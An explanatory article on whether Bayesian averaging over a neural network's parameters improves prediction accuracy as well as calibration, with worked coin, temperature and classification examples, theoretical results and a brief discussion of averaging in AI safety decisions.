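# Does Averaging over a Neural Network's Possible Parameters Make Its Predictions More Accurate?

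## What does it mean to ignore epistemic uncertainty?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters or weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each possible answer, such as "cat" or "dog". Training searches for parameter values that make these outputs match the known answers in a set of examples. It ends with one setting of the parameters, and ordinarily every later prediction uses only that setting.

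Many other parameter settings would usually have matched the examples about as well. Bayesian statistics, which describes unknowns with probability distributions, can instead average the predictions of all the settings, weighting each by how well the data and prior assumptions support it. Researchers have mostly valued this averaging because it makes a network's confidence more realistic. It is less settled whether it also makes the network's best guess right more often.

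### From one setting to an average

Write w for a setting of all the parameters, D for the training data, x for a new input and y for its unknown answer. The likelihood, p(D|w), is the probability that the network with setting w gives to the answers in the training data, so it is high when the setting fits well. The prior, p(w), is a distribution over settings that the modeller chooses before seeing the data. A common choice is a bell curve centred on zero, which favours small weights. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over settings after the data have come in:

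p(w|D) = p(D|w) p(w) / p(D)

The denominator does not depend on w and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Ordinary training already uses part of Bayes' rule. The negative logarithm of the posterior is the sum of a likelihood term, a prior term and a constant. The likelihood term is the usual training loss, and the prior term is the penalty on large weights that practitioners add to prevent overfitting. Minimising their sum therefore finds the peak of the posterior, ŵ, as *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Denmark, explains. The plug-in prediction, p(y|x,ŵ), uses that one setting of the parameters as if it were certainly right.

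The Bayesian average uses the whole posterior:

p(y|x,D) = ∫ p(y|x,w) p(w|D) dw

The posterior predictive, also called the Bayesian model average, averages the predictions that every setting w makes for the new input, weighting each by the posterior probability of that setting. Averaging out the parameters in this way is called marginalisation, and the formula follows from the basic rules of probability. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, treat ordinary training as a crude version of the same calculation. It replaces the posterior with an infinitely narrow spike at ŵ, which gives the plug-in prediction.

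Suppose a coin of unknown bias has landed heads on each of its first three tosses. Here w is the probability of heads, and the prior is flat, so every value of w is equally likely beforehand. The likelihood of three heads is w³, which peaks at w = 1, so the plug-in prediction gives heads a probability of 1 on the next toss. The posterior density is 4w³, which is still substantial at values such as w = 0.7, and averaging over it gives heads a probability of 0.8. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Wilson, 2019) points out that, in general, a flat prior doesn't change where the peak lies but may greatly change the average.

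### Two kinds of uncertainty

Someone betting on the next toss of that coin is unsure for two reasons. First, they don't know the coin's bias, and three tosses provide little evidence about it. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing which explanation of the data is right. Second, even if they knew the bias exactly, they could not predict how a particular toss would land. This remaining randomness is aleatoric uncertainty. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses the same example and adds a person who has tossed the coin a thousand times. If 600 of those tosses came up heads, the plug-in prediction and the Bayesian average agree to three decimal places, but the outcome of the next toss is still uncertain.

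Researchers usually quantify the two parts using entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the Bayesian average. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual settings' predictions, and the epistemic part is the remainder, which grows as those predictions differ more. For the coin that landed heads three times, the total is 0.50 in natural-logarithm units, with 0.42 aleatoric and 0.08 epistemic. A plug-in prediction has no epistemic part because it uses only one setting. Ignoring epistemic uncertainty means predicting as though that part were zero.

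Textbooks and surveys commonly define epistemic uncertainty as the reducible part, as *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) does, or as uncertainty about parameters that more data should reduce, as in *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). But the additional data may have to include kinds of input that are missing from the training set. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case with two kinds of input and a hidden fact that is either 0 or 1. All the training examples are of the first kind, and their labels are fair coin flips whatever the hidden fact is. The label of the second kind equals the hidden fact. No number of examples of the first kind would reveal the hidden fact, but one example of the second kind would. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, also stress that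 the same variability can count as aleatoric under one choice of model and input features and as epistemic under another.

### Accuracy, calibration and log loss

Accuracy is how often the class the network rates most probable is correct. For numerical answers, the corresponding measure is squared error. Calibration is how closely the network's stated confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that, of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The paper measures calibration by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, then averaging the gap between average confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by bin size. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true answer. It rewards both accuracy and calibration, and penalizes confident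 mistakes heavily.

Some of these measures can improve while another stays the same. For example, a network might sort 100 images into two classes, always give its chosen class a probability of 0.9, and be right 70 times. Its accuracy is then 70%, its calibration error is 20 percentage points, and its average log loss is 0.76. Lowering every 0.9 to 0.7 reduces the calibration error to zero and the log loss to 0.61, but accuracy stays at 70% because the chosen classes don't change.

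Guo and colleagues did nearly this to real networks. Their method, temperature scaling, divides a network's raw scores by one number before turning them into probabilities. This keeps the classes in the same order, so the network's best guesses don't change. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it cut the calibration error of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. They also found that late in one training run on the same images, log loss on the test data got worse while the share of wrong answers fell from 29% to 27%. Better calibration or lower log loss from averaging is therefore not enough to show that averaging gets more answers right.

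### Why the data leave the parameters open

The gap between the plug-in prediction and the Bayesian average depends on how much uncertainty about the parameters remains in the posterior. For a large network, a great deal usually remains. A small example shows why. A parabola has three coefficients, so two data points are not enough to determine it. Every curve y = x + c·x(x − 1) passes through (0, 0) and (1, 1), whatever the value of c, but the curves differ away from those points. At x = 3, the curve with c = 0 gives 3 and the curve with c = 1 gives 9.

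Networks are often in the same position on a far larger scale. Some changes to the parameters don't affect the function. Swapping two internal units along with their connections is one example, and averaging over such copies adds nothing. Averaging matters only when equally good settings give different answers on new inputs. Wilson points to Garipov and colleagues (2018), who found large connected valleys of parameter settings with very low loss, along which the networks made meaningfully different predictions on test data.

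Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured the effect in medical imaging. For each combination of five diagnostic tasks and four network designs, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. Of these 1,000 networks, all but two were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best of their group. Yet the share of cases whose diagnosis depended on which of the 50 networks made it ranged from 1.2%, for one design on blood cells, to 50%, for another on breast ultrasound.

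The 50% figure counts every case where at least one of the 50 networks disagrees with the others, which is a much weaker condition than two networks disagreeing half the time. The accuracies were "indistinguishable" partly because the test sets were small; within one ultrasound group, they differed by up to 16%. Still, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) also reports conflicting predictions, on up to about half of cases, among models of similar accuracy that differ in random training factors. The phenomenon is common enough to have several names, including predictive multiplicity, the Rashomon effect and, in industry, churn (*Model Agreement via Anchoring*, 2026).

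Networks with more parameters do not necessarily disagree more. Lockfisch and colleagues also compared a network of 5.3 million parameters with one of 19.5 million. On retinal scans, the larger design raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of scans on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. On X-rays, accuracy did not improve and agreement hardly changed. They connect this pattern to an earlier result that, when an ensemble is well calibrated, two independently trained networks disagree about as often as each of them errs. If so, averaging can change fewer answers as networks become more accurate.

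### Two claims about averaging

Wilson, and then Wilson and Izmailov, drew two conclusions from this picture. The first is that when many settings fit the data but disagree about a new input, picking one of them hides the disagreement and makes the prediction overconfident. Wilson and Izmailov call this the fundamental reason that modern networks are miscalibrated.

Ignoring epistemic uncertainty seems to be a real cause of overconfidence, but probably not the only one. Guo and colleagues describe another: once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can keep lowering its loss by raising its confidence. Their correction, which adjusts a single number, removes most of the calibration error without any averaging. But Gillis and Trappenberg warn that a network corrected this way can still be confidently wrong when the data change. They also report that newer networks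 are often better calibrated than the ones that first prompted this research. According to the Danish thesis, larger models and datasets reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

Second, Wilson writes that ignoring epistemic uncertainty leads to "worse accuracy in point predictions", meaning the answers themselves, because it keeps one compelling explanation of the data and discards the others. Wilson and Izmailov call improved accuracy an "often overlooked" benefit of averaging, and expect the improvement to be significant when many good parameter settings give different answers in some cases.

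Averaging makes almost no difference if the posterior is sharply peaked and the parameter settings near the peak make similar predictions. Bayesian averaging also assumes that exactly one setting is correct, and it spreads weight over several only because the data cannot yet identify which one. As data accumulate, the weight concentrates on a single setting, so if the truth is a combination of several, the average may do worse with more data.

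The second claim does not follow from the first. With the coin, averaging moved the probability of heads from 1 to 0.8, but heads remained the best guess. Accuracy rises only if the average puts a different class first on some inputs and is right on those inputs more often than the single setting was. One theoretical reason to expect this is that the Bayesian average is the best available prediction when the prior and likelihood are correct, but nobody can guarantee that they are correct for a real network. This matters in practice because if averaging only repaired confidence, temperature scaling would be a strong rival, since it takes a fraction of a second. Averaging might also correct some wrong answers, which temperature scaling can never do.

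### Ways to approximate the average

Testing the second claim is hard because nobody can compute the integral exactly for a modern network. The integral runs over every parameter, and Wilson mentions networks with 30 million parameters. So researchers rely on approximations, which vary widely in quality.

Monte Carlo sampling draws a number of parameter settings from the posterior and averages their predictions. Markov chain Monte Carlo obtains these draws by moving through parameter space in random steps, designed so that in the long run it visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. It represents the posterior accurately but takes a lot of computation. Variational inference picks a simple family of distributions, usually bell curves, and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve around ŵ, with a width that depends on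 how sharply the loss curves there, and can be added to a network after training.

Dropout at test time switches off a random selection of the network's units, repeats the prediction with different selections, and averages the results. It takes little compute, but like most variational methods it tends to stay close to one solution. To build a deep ensemble, researchers separately train several networks of the same design, often five, from different random starts and average their predictions. Each additional network requires more training compute, but the networks usually end up in quite different regions of parameter space.

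The inventors of deep ensembles presented them as an alternative to Bayesian methods. Wilson and Izmailov argue that they are a form of Bayesian averaging, and often a better one than methods called Bayesian. They reason that the integral adds up predictions, so two neighbouring settings that predict the same thing contribute little more than one. A few good settings with different predictions can therefore come closer to the true average than many draws from a single region. However, the ensemble's members are not drawn in proportion to the posterior. A gain in accuracy from a deep ensemble is thus direct evidence that combining networks helps, but it is evidence for the Bayesian average only to the extent that the ensemble resembles it.

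## Why does relying on one explanation change the answer itself?

With only three explanations, we can compute the Bayesian average in one line of arithmetic and see how averaging can change the answer as well as the confidence.

Suppose the data leave three plausible explanations, with posterior weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. In a network, each would be a group of parameter settings that make the same predictions. For a new input, the most probable explanation predicts class A and the other two predict class B. For simplicity, each gives its predicted class a probability of 1.

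The plug-in prediction uses only the leading explanation, so it predicts A. This is right only if the leading explanation is right, so the expected error rate is 60%. The Bayesian average gives B a probability of 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, so it predicts B, with an expected error rate of 40%. The most probable explanation can therefore predict a class that is not the most probable one for this input. Mitchell works through nearly the same case, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, in *Bayesian Learning*, a chapter of the 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*.

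The average also depends on how strongly each explanation favours an answer, so it can differ from a weighted vote. Suppose the leading explanation, with 40% of the weight, gives A a probability of 0.95, while the other two, with 60% between them, each give A a probability of 0.40. The average probability of A is 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.62. The answer is A, even though the explanations favouring B have more weight, because they favour it only slightly.

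### The same example with numbers

Suppose the three explanations predict a number, such as tomorrow's temperature, and give 10, 20 and 22 degrees. Their weighted average is 0.40 × 10 + 0.35 × 20 + 0.25 × 22 = 16.5 degrees. If one of the explanations is exactly right, this forecast will miss by at least 3.5 degrees, but it still has the lowest expected squared error.

To see why, write y for the true value and a for the prediction. The error y − a equals (y − 16.5) + (16.5 − a). Squaring this and averaging over the posterior gives

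E[(y − a)²] = E[(y − 16.5)²] + (a − 16.5)²

The cross term vanishes because y − 16.5 averages to zero. The first term on the right is the variance of the three predictions, 0.40 × 6.5² + 0.35 × 3.5² + 0.25 × 5.5² = 28.75, and it doesn't depend on a. So any prediction other than 16.5 adds the square of its distance from 16.5 to this variance. The leading explanation's prediction adds 6.5² = 42.25, for a total of 71.0.

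| Prediction | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 10 (leading explanation, weight 0.40) | 71.0 |
| 22 (weight 0.25) | 59.0 |
| One explanation drawn at random by weight | 57.5 |
| 20 (weight 0.35) | 41.0 |
| 16.5 (Bayesian average) | 28.75 |

The leading explanation does worst of all. It has the most weight, but the other two lie close together and far from it.

Drawing one explanation at random, in proportion to its weight, gives exactly twice the expected squared error of the average. The draw has the same distribution as the truth, so its expected squared distance from the average of 16.5 adds another 28.75. In the class example, a random draw gives A with probability 0.40 and B with probability 0.60, so it errs 0.40 × 0.60 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 48% of the time. Mitchell cites a general result that, under certain conditions, a random draw from the posterior errs at most twice as often as the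 Bayesian average. A random draw may be the more relevant comparison for neural networks, since training from a random start usually ends at one of many good settings and not at the single highest peak.

Averaging does not remove the epistemic part of the error, 28.75. If the temperature also varies randomly under each explanation, the variance of that noise adds to every row of the table. *Bayesian Prediction for Artificial Intelligence* (Self and Cheeseman, 2013), which dates from a 1987 conference, splits the variance of a prediction into the same two terms: the average variance within each explanation and the variance between the explanations' mean predictions. A plug-in prediction leaves out the second term, so it can be overconfident and off-centre.

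The best single number also depends on how the user measures error. For absolute error, the best prediction is the weighted median, 20, which has an expected error of 4.5 degrees, compared with 5.2 for the average. Self and Cheeseman therefore recommend computing the whole averaged distribution before choosing a number. A scientist who measures the strength of steel doesn't know how others will use the figure, and a distribution lets each of them choose the best answer for their purpose.

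### When the average is the best guess

Both results hold for any number of explanations. For squared error, the derivation is the same with 16.5 replaced by m, the mean of the Bayesian average. The expected squared error of a prediction a is the variance of y plus (a − m)², which is smallest when a = m. If y is the temperature itself, m is the posterior mean of the explanations' predictions.

In classification, an answer c is right with probability p(c|x,D), so its expected error rate is 1 − p(c|x,D). The class with the highest probability under the Bayesian average therefore has the lowest expected error rate.

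Both proofs use the Bayesian average itself to calculate the expected error. They therefore assume that outcomes occur with those probabilities, which requires a correct prior and likelihood. Mitchell's guarantee is that no method using the same explanations and the same prior knowledge does better "on average". This average is taken over many imagined cases in which an explanation is drawn from the prior and then used to generate data.

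Averaging can give a worse answer in a particular case. If the leading explanation happens to be true, A was the right answer. The same is true of the coin from earlier. Suppose its bias is drawn from a flat distribution and someone estimates it from three tosses. Using the share of heads gives a mean squared error of 1/18, or 0.056, while the Bayesian average, (heads + 1)/5, gives 1/30, or 0.033. But if the coin has two heads, the share of heads always gives the correct value of 1, while the Bayesian average gives 0.8.

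Wrong weights can reverse the result. If explanations like the leading one were right in 70% of such cases instead of 40%, A would be the better answer, and the proofs would not show this. The blog post *Will Conformal Predictions Replace Bayesian Inference?* argues that Bayesian predictions should be more accurate than point estimates, with the same condition, "assuming the model is sound". *Bootstrap prediction and Bayesian prediction under misspecified models* (Fushiki, 2005) proves that when the model excludes the truth and there is enough data, averaging models refitted to resampled versions of the data gives a lower log loss than the Bayesian average.

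### Counting mistakes without trusting the prior

Some guarantees hold even if the prior is wrong, as long as the true explanation is on the list. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* compares two learners that predict a sequence one step at a time, using explanations that each predict every step with certainty. MDL (minimum description length) uses the explanation that best combines simplicity and fit.

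The MDL learner predicts with one explanation until it fails, then moves on to the next. With m explanations, it can make m − 1 mistakes. The Bayesian learner predicts with the weighted majority of the explanations that have not yet failed, so each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. Because the true explanation is never eliminated, the learner can make at most log₂(1/w) mistakes, where w is the true explanation's prior weight.

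With 1,000 equally weighted explanations, a learner that trusts one at a time makes at most 999 mistakes, while a learner that averages over all of them makes at most 9. The one-at-a-time learner reaches its limit if explanation 1 is wrong only at step 1, explanation 2 only at step 2, and so on, and it trusts them in that order. It is then wrong 999 times in a row, although nearly all the explanations predict correctly at every step.

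This result is about accuracy, but real explanations rarely predict with certainty. For explanations that give probabilities, *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction* bounds the total squared error of the predicted probabilities over the whole sequence. The bound grows as 1/w for MDL and as ln(1/w) for the Bayesian average. When w = 1/1,000, 1/w is 1,000 and ln(1/w) is about 7. Some cases reach the larger bound. But under additional assumptions, such as independent observations and a reasonable prior over a continuous parameter, the two methods behave similarly. *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences* adds that both converge to the truth, although MDL can take exponentially longer.

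Choosing an explanation that is only nearly the best can make predictions much worse. *Prediction Under Imperfect Compression* (2026) studies a learner that may accept any explanation whose score is within a fixed percentage of the best score. In one construction, the learner can accept an explanation that has only memorised the data, however long the sequence becomes. Its expected squared error on the next step then stays at 1/4 or more, the same as predicting a fair coin's next toss with complete certainty. Neural network training also finds only approximate optima, but this construction doesn't show that training would end up at such a bad one.

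### A high peak can contain little probability

So far each explanation has had a nonzero probability. A network's parameters are continuous, so any exact setting has probability zero, and training instead searches for the setting with the highest probability density. Density is probability per unit volume of parameter space, so a narrow peak can be very high and still contain little probability.

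Suppose a network has one parameter, which lies between 0 and 1. The posterior density is 10 on an interval of width 0.01 and about 0.91 everywhere else. The peak is eleven times as high as its surroundings but contains only 10% of the probability. If settings in the narrow interval predict A with certainty and all the others predict B, the plug-in prediction, which uses only the setting with the highest density, is A. Its expected error rate is 90%, compared with 10% for the average, which predicts B.

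A more extreme case comes from classical statistics. *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction* (George, Liang and Xu, 2012) reviews the problem of estimating several unknown means from one noisy measurement of each. Charles Stein showed that with three or more means, averaging over the posterior from one particular prior gives a lower expected total squared error than using the raw measurements, whatever the true means are. But that prior and its posterior both have infinite density where all the means are zero, so choosing the most probable setting would estimate every mean as zero, regardless of the measurements.

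The difference between density and probability grows with the number of parameters. Take 1,000 independent weights, each with a standard bell-curve distribution. The density is highest where all the weights are zero, but nearly all the probability lies at a distance of about 32 from that point, the square root of 1,000. That alone does not make the centre a bad choice, because if the prediction were a linear function of the weights, the centre would give exactly the same answer as the average. But neural networks are not linear in their weights, so the two answers can differ.

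### Curved functions

For a curved function, the average of the outputs differs from the output at the average input. Suppose the prediction is exp(w), and w has a standard normal (bell-curve) distribution. The average w is 0, and exp(0) = 1. But the average of exp(w) is exp(1/2), or about 1.65, because moving w above zero raises the prediction more than moving it the same distance below zero lowers it. For example, changing w from 0 to 1 raises the prediction by 1.72, while changing it from 0 to −1 lowers the prediction by only 0.63.

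The plug-in prediction can even depend on which parameter is used to write the same model. The density of w peaks at 0, which gives a prediction of 1. If the parameter is v = exp(w) instead, the density peaks at about 0.37, which becomes the prediction. The average prediction is 1.65 in either case.

When the uncertainty about the parameter w is small, the average prediction differs from the plug-in prediction by roughly half the variance of w times the second derivative of f, which measures the curvature. The gap therefore grows with both the uncertainty and the curvature.

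Self and Cheeseman's main numerical example works this way, although they explain it in terms of variance. A manufacturer has found 6% of its cotter pins defective. It sells them in boxes of 100 and guarantees at most 10 defective pins per box. Treating 6% as the exact defect rate implies that 3.8% of boxes will break the guarantee. But if the manufacturer knows the rate only from a sample of 100 pins, averaging over the possible rates gives 9.9%. The expected number of defective pins per box is 6 in both calculations. The share of bad boxes differs because a defect rate a little above 6% raises it much more than a rate a little below 6% lowers it.

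With a sample of 1,000 pins the answer is 4.5%, and with 100,000 it is almost the same as the plug-in figure. However, Self and Cheeseman point out that the plug-in method's accuracy depends on how large the sample is relative to the number of pins the manufacturer wants to predict. Even after a million pins, the method gives poor predictions about the next several million taken together.

### How much does the average gain in theory?

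In 1996 the statistician Fumiyasu Komaki proved a general theorem about when averaging beats a plug-in prediction. The theorem compares the two by Kullback–Leibler risk, which is how much a prediction's expected log loss exceeds that of the true probabilities.

A plug-in prediction always belongs to the family that the modeller chose, such as the family of bell curves. The Bayesian average usually doesn't, because a mixture of bell curves with different centres and widths is not itself a bell curve. Komaki showed that, once there is enough data, shifting the plug-in prediction out of the family in a particular direction lowers the risk, whatever the true parameter value. The Bayesian average includes this shift. *Nonparametric bootstrap prediction* (Fushiki, Komaki and Aihara, 2005) gives a formula for it. The formula consists mainly of second derivatives of the predicted probabilities, weighted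 by the uncertainty about the parameters, so the shift is the same curvature effect as before.

The theorem requires that the family contain the truth but, unlike the guarantee in Mitchell's textbook, does not average performance over the prior. The gain is usually small. With N observations and d parameters, the risk is about d/(2N), while the gain shrinks as 1/N². Fushiki and colleagues study an average over resampled data that makes the same correction, and calculate a gain of 3/(4N²) for a bell curve with unknown centre and width. At N = 100, that is 0.000075 out of a risk of about 0.01, or less than 1%.

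The gain is much larger when someone predicts many outcomes together, because an error in the parameters then affects all of them. Yano and Komaki (2015), in *Information criteria for multistep ahead predictions*, prove that the average has the lower risk here for any smooth prior. Their formulas imply that when someone uses 100 observations to predict the next 100 together, the average has a risk of 0.35 per parameter, 31% lower than the plug-in prediction's 0.50. This agrees with Self and Cheeseman's remark about the next several million pins.

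Neural networks break one of the assumptions behind these formulas. Komaki's theory concerns regular models, in which different parameter settings give different predictions and the data eventually single out one setting. Networks are singular, which means that whole regions of settings can give the same predictions. According to *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), the average and the plug-in prediction have the same leading risk term, d/(2N), in a regular model. In a singular model, the leading terms are λ/N for the average and C/N for the plug-in prediction, and C is generally greater than λ. The advantage of averaging then remains a non-negligible share of the total risk as data accumulate. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) states that the plug-in term can be much larger than the term for the average. *Asymptotic Equivalence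 of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion* (2010) describes maximum likelihood, which picks the setting that fits the data best, as inappropriate for singular models.

This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect a substantial gain for neural networks in particular, but it has two limits. The formula applies to the exact average, and *Deep Learning is Singular* warns that an approximate average may follow a different one. The formula also concerns log loss, as Komaki's theorem does. George and colleagues describe a 1975 result that shows why the choice of loss matters. When a bell curve has a known width and an unknown centre, averaging under a flat prior gives a lower risk than the plug-in prediction wherever the true centre is. But averaging only widens the predicted curve, so the point prediction doesn't change.

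In *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) give three reasons to expect the average to beat a single parameter setting: theory of this kind, the greater robustness of averaged predictions in classical statistics, and the good performance of earlier network ensembles. They then test whether it does.

### Why training may settle on one explanation

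*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard training objectives give a learner no reason to spread its belief over several explanations. A learner that puts all its belief in one of several equally good explanations scores as well as one that considers them all.

If two explanations give the same probability to every training example, any mixture of the two does as well, so the training loss is the same for either explanation or a mixture. A Bayesian objective does distinguish these cases, because it rewards covering all the plausible explanations. Bengio and colleagues note that some variants of standard objectives, which add a reward for keeping the distribution spread out, have a similar effect.

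Bengio and colleagues give the example of a safety decision in which two explanations fit the observations equally well, but only one predicts that a proposed action is harmful. They want the system to estimate the overall probability of harm instead of arbitrarily choosing one explanation. If each explanation has a weight of one half and predicts with certainty, the probability of harm is 50%. A system that relied only on the explanation predicting no harm would estimate it at zero.

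Averaging doesn't improve accuracy here, because a probability of 50% favours neither answer to the question "is this harmful?", but it can still change the decision. Suppose that causing harm is a loss of 100 and not acting is a loss of 1. Acting then has an expected loss of 50, so it is better not to act, but the system that predicts no risk would act anyway. The same reasoning applies to ambiguous instructions. Bengio and colleagues propose that the system reject an action even if only some of the sufficiently plausible readings of a safety rule make it dangerous.

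Their argument shows that the training loss does not penalise settling on one explanation, but not how often trained networks do so or how many wrong answers result. They also want to average over cause-and-effect theories that a neural network generates, with shorter theories favoured in advance, rather than over settings of the network's weights. They acknowledge that researchers have tried the necessary methods only in narrow domains, on theories short enough for networks much smaller than the leading AI systems to generate.

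### Keeping every explanation, or only the best

Keeping several explanations is an old idea. In *Parsimonious Inference*, Duersch and Catanach (2021) use the name "Epicurean principle", after the Greek philosopher Epicurus, for retaining multiple explanations according to how plausible each one is. A Bayesian can follow both this principle and Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, even though the two may seem to conflict. The prior gives complicated explanations less weight, but the average still includes them.

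Self and Cheeseman argued for averaging in AI systems decades before modern deep learning. They call choosing the best model and predicting from it "abduction", and averaging over all the models "transduction". In their example, a military commander doesn't know which of two places an enemy is hiding in. Planning only for the likelier place could be disastrous, even if the other is much less likely. They also argue that people would judge a machine in the commander's position by how well it predicted the enemy, and would care about its internal models only if they led to good predictions. If so, the machine doesn't have to pick a best model.

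Scientists normally assume that the current best theory is correct and base all their predictions on it. Self and Cheeseman call this a good heuristic, and it is the main reply to their own argument. It saves working out what every rival theory predicts, and the difference is very slight once one theory is overwhelmingly likely. If the weights in the temperature example change to 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the average becomes 10.54 degrees. Predicting 10 then has an expected squared error of 5.88, compared with 5.59 for the average. Using only the leading explanation now increases the expected squared error by 5%, down from 147% with the original weights.

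They object to building the shortcut into a machine because the machine can't detect when the shortcut stops working. A statistician with a small sample would know not to treat an estimate as exact, but an automatic system needs either a rule for such cases or a method that works with any amount of data. Even so, they recommend averaging only when a wrong decision would be worse than the extra work of averaging.

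In a neural network, no single parameter setting holds most of the posterior weight. The shortcut of using just one setting can still work on a given input if most of the weight belongs to settings that predict the same class.

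## When does averaging leave the best guess unchanged?

If every plausible parameter setting gives the same class the highest probability for an input, that class also has the highest average probability. Averaging can therefore change the best guess only on inputs where the settings disagree about which class is most probable. Even on those inputs it may not change the guess, and with two classes it never does under one common approximation.

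### Two classes and a bell curve

A network that chooses between two classes, A and B, needs only one raw score, called the logit. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the logit z into a probability for A, which is above 50% when z is positive and below 50% when z is negative. If the parameters are uncertain, so is the logit. Suppose it follows a bell curve with mean a and variance s². MacKay (1992), in *The evidence framework applied to classification networks*, argued that the classifier should output the average of σ(z) over this uncertainty and not the single value σ(a). The average has no exact formula, but it is close to

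σ(κa), where κ = 1/√(1 + πs²/8)

Since κ is at most 1, averaging moves the probability towards 50%, and moves it further when the variance is larger. MacKay called this "moderation". With a = 1 and s² = 4, κ is 0.62 and the probability of A falls from 0.73 to 0.65, so A is still the best guess.

Averaging never changes the predicted class, whether we use the exact average or the approximation. A bell curve centered at a is symmetric, so the logits a + u and a − u are equally likely. With a = 1 and u = 2, they are 3 and −1, which give A probabilities of 0.95 and 0.27. The second setting predicts B, but the average probability of A is 0.61. In general, if a is positive, then a − u is greater than −(a + u), so σ(a − u) is greater than σ(−(a + u)), which equals 1 − σ(a + u). The two probabilities therefore add up to more than 1, so every pair averages above one half, and so does the whole curve.

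The proof uses only the symmetry around the plug-in logit. The earlier example with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 also had two classes, but averaging changed the answer because most of the weight was on the other side of the boundary from the leading explanation. A symmetric approximation rules out such cases, whatever the true posterior looks like.

MacKay reported that moderation improved performance. With two classes and a 50% threshold, any such improvement must be in the probabilities. Averaging can improve them in ways that temperature scaling cannot, because κ depends on the input. For example, averaging lowers the probability for a logit of 2 with a variance of 20 from 0.88 to 0.66, while a logit of 1 with no variance stays at 0.73, so the first prediction becomes the less confident of the two. Someone who checks the least confident predictions by hand would then check different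 ones, and might catch more mistakes, although the network's predicted classes are the same.

The difference is largest far from the training data. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) studies a very common type of network whose confidence approaches 100% as an input moves away from the data. It proves that averaging over a bell curve of possible weights keeps the confidence below a limit. In the simplest case, multiplying the input by 10 multiplies both the mean and the standard deviation of the logit by 10, so a logit of 1 with variance 4 becomes a logit of 10 with variance 400. The plug-in probability rises from 73% to 99.995%, but the averaged probability rises only from 65% to 69% and goes no higher however far the input moves.

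Kristiadi and colleagues also prove that their approximation does not move the boundary between the two classes, so adding the bell curve to a trained network can neither lower nor raise its accuracy. They present the guarantee against lower accuracy as a practical advantage over dropout at test time, which can move the boundary.

### Linearised networks

Even if the weights follow a bell curve, a network's output generally doesn't, because the network is not linear in its weights. Kristiadi and colleagues get around this by replacing the network with a straight-line approximation near the trained setting ŵ. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, develop the same idea for the Laplace approximation, which centres a bell curve on ŵ. They predict with

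f_lin(x, w) = f(x, ŵ) + J(x)(w − ŵ)

where J(x) lists how fast the output changes as each parameter moves away from ŵ. Under the bell curve, w − ŵ averages to zero, so the second term disappears from the mean and leaves f(x, ŵ), the output of the original network. In regression, the mean prediction is therefore exactly what it was before, and so is its squared error on every input. The method only adds error bars, with variance J(x)ΣJ(x)ᵀ, where Σ describes the width of the bell curve.

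Linearising a network removes the effect of curvature, which made exp(w) average 1.65 when the plug-in prediction was 1. The straight-line approximation to exp(w) near w = 0 is 1 + w, which averages 1 because w averages 0.

Linearising is still worthwhile because, as Immer and colleagues point out, the usual shortcut for calculating Σ already treats the network as linear, so predicting with the original, curved network is inconsistent and can be harmful. In one of their examples, a small model learns a step from class 0 to class 1, but the steepness of the step is uncertain. The true posterior supports only positive slopes, but the bell curve is symmetric and extends to negative ones, where the curved model predicts the classes the wrong way round. Averaging over those slopes makes the curved model's predictions worse, while the linearised model's predictions remain sensible.

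The result for regression depends on centring the bell curve at the trained network. Training usually stops a little short of the exact peak, so refitting the linearised model moves the centre and changes the predictions.

### A third class

With three classes, the average can predict a class that no individual setting predicts. Suppose two parameter settings are equally likely. One gives classes A, B and C probabilities of 0.55, 0.45 and 0, and the other gives 0, 0.45 and 0.55. The first predicts A and the second predicts C. Their average is 0.275, 0.45 and 0.275, so the Bayesian average predicts B. If all these probabilities are correct, predicting B is right 45% of the time, while always predicting A or always predicting C is right only 27.5% of the time.

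Symmetry around the trained network no longer guarantees that the answer stays the same either. Suppose the trained network gives A, B and C logits of 0.9, 1 and 0.5, or probabilities of 36%, 40% and 24%, so it predicts B. Suppose also that, given the data, two parameter settings on opposite sides of the trained network are equally likely. One raises the logit of A by 3 and lowers that of C by 3, and the other does the reverse. Both settings give B a low probability, so the averages are 47% for A, 6% for B and 46% for C, and the answer changes from B to A.

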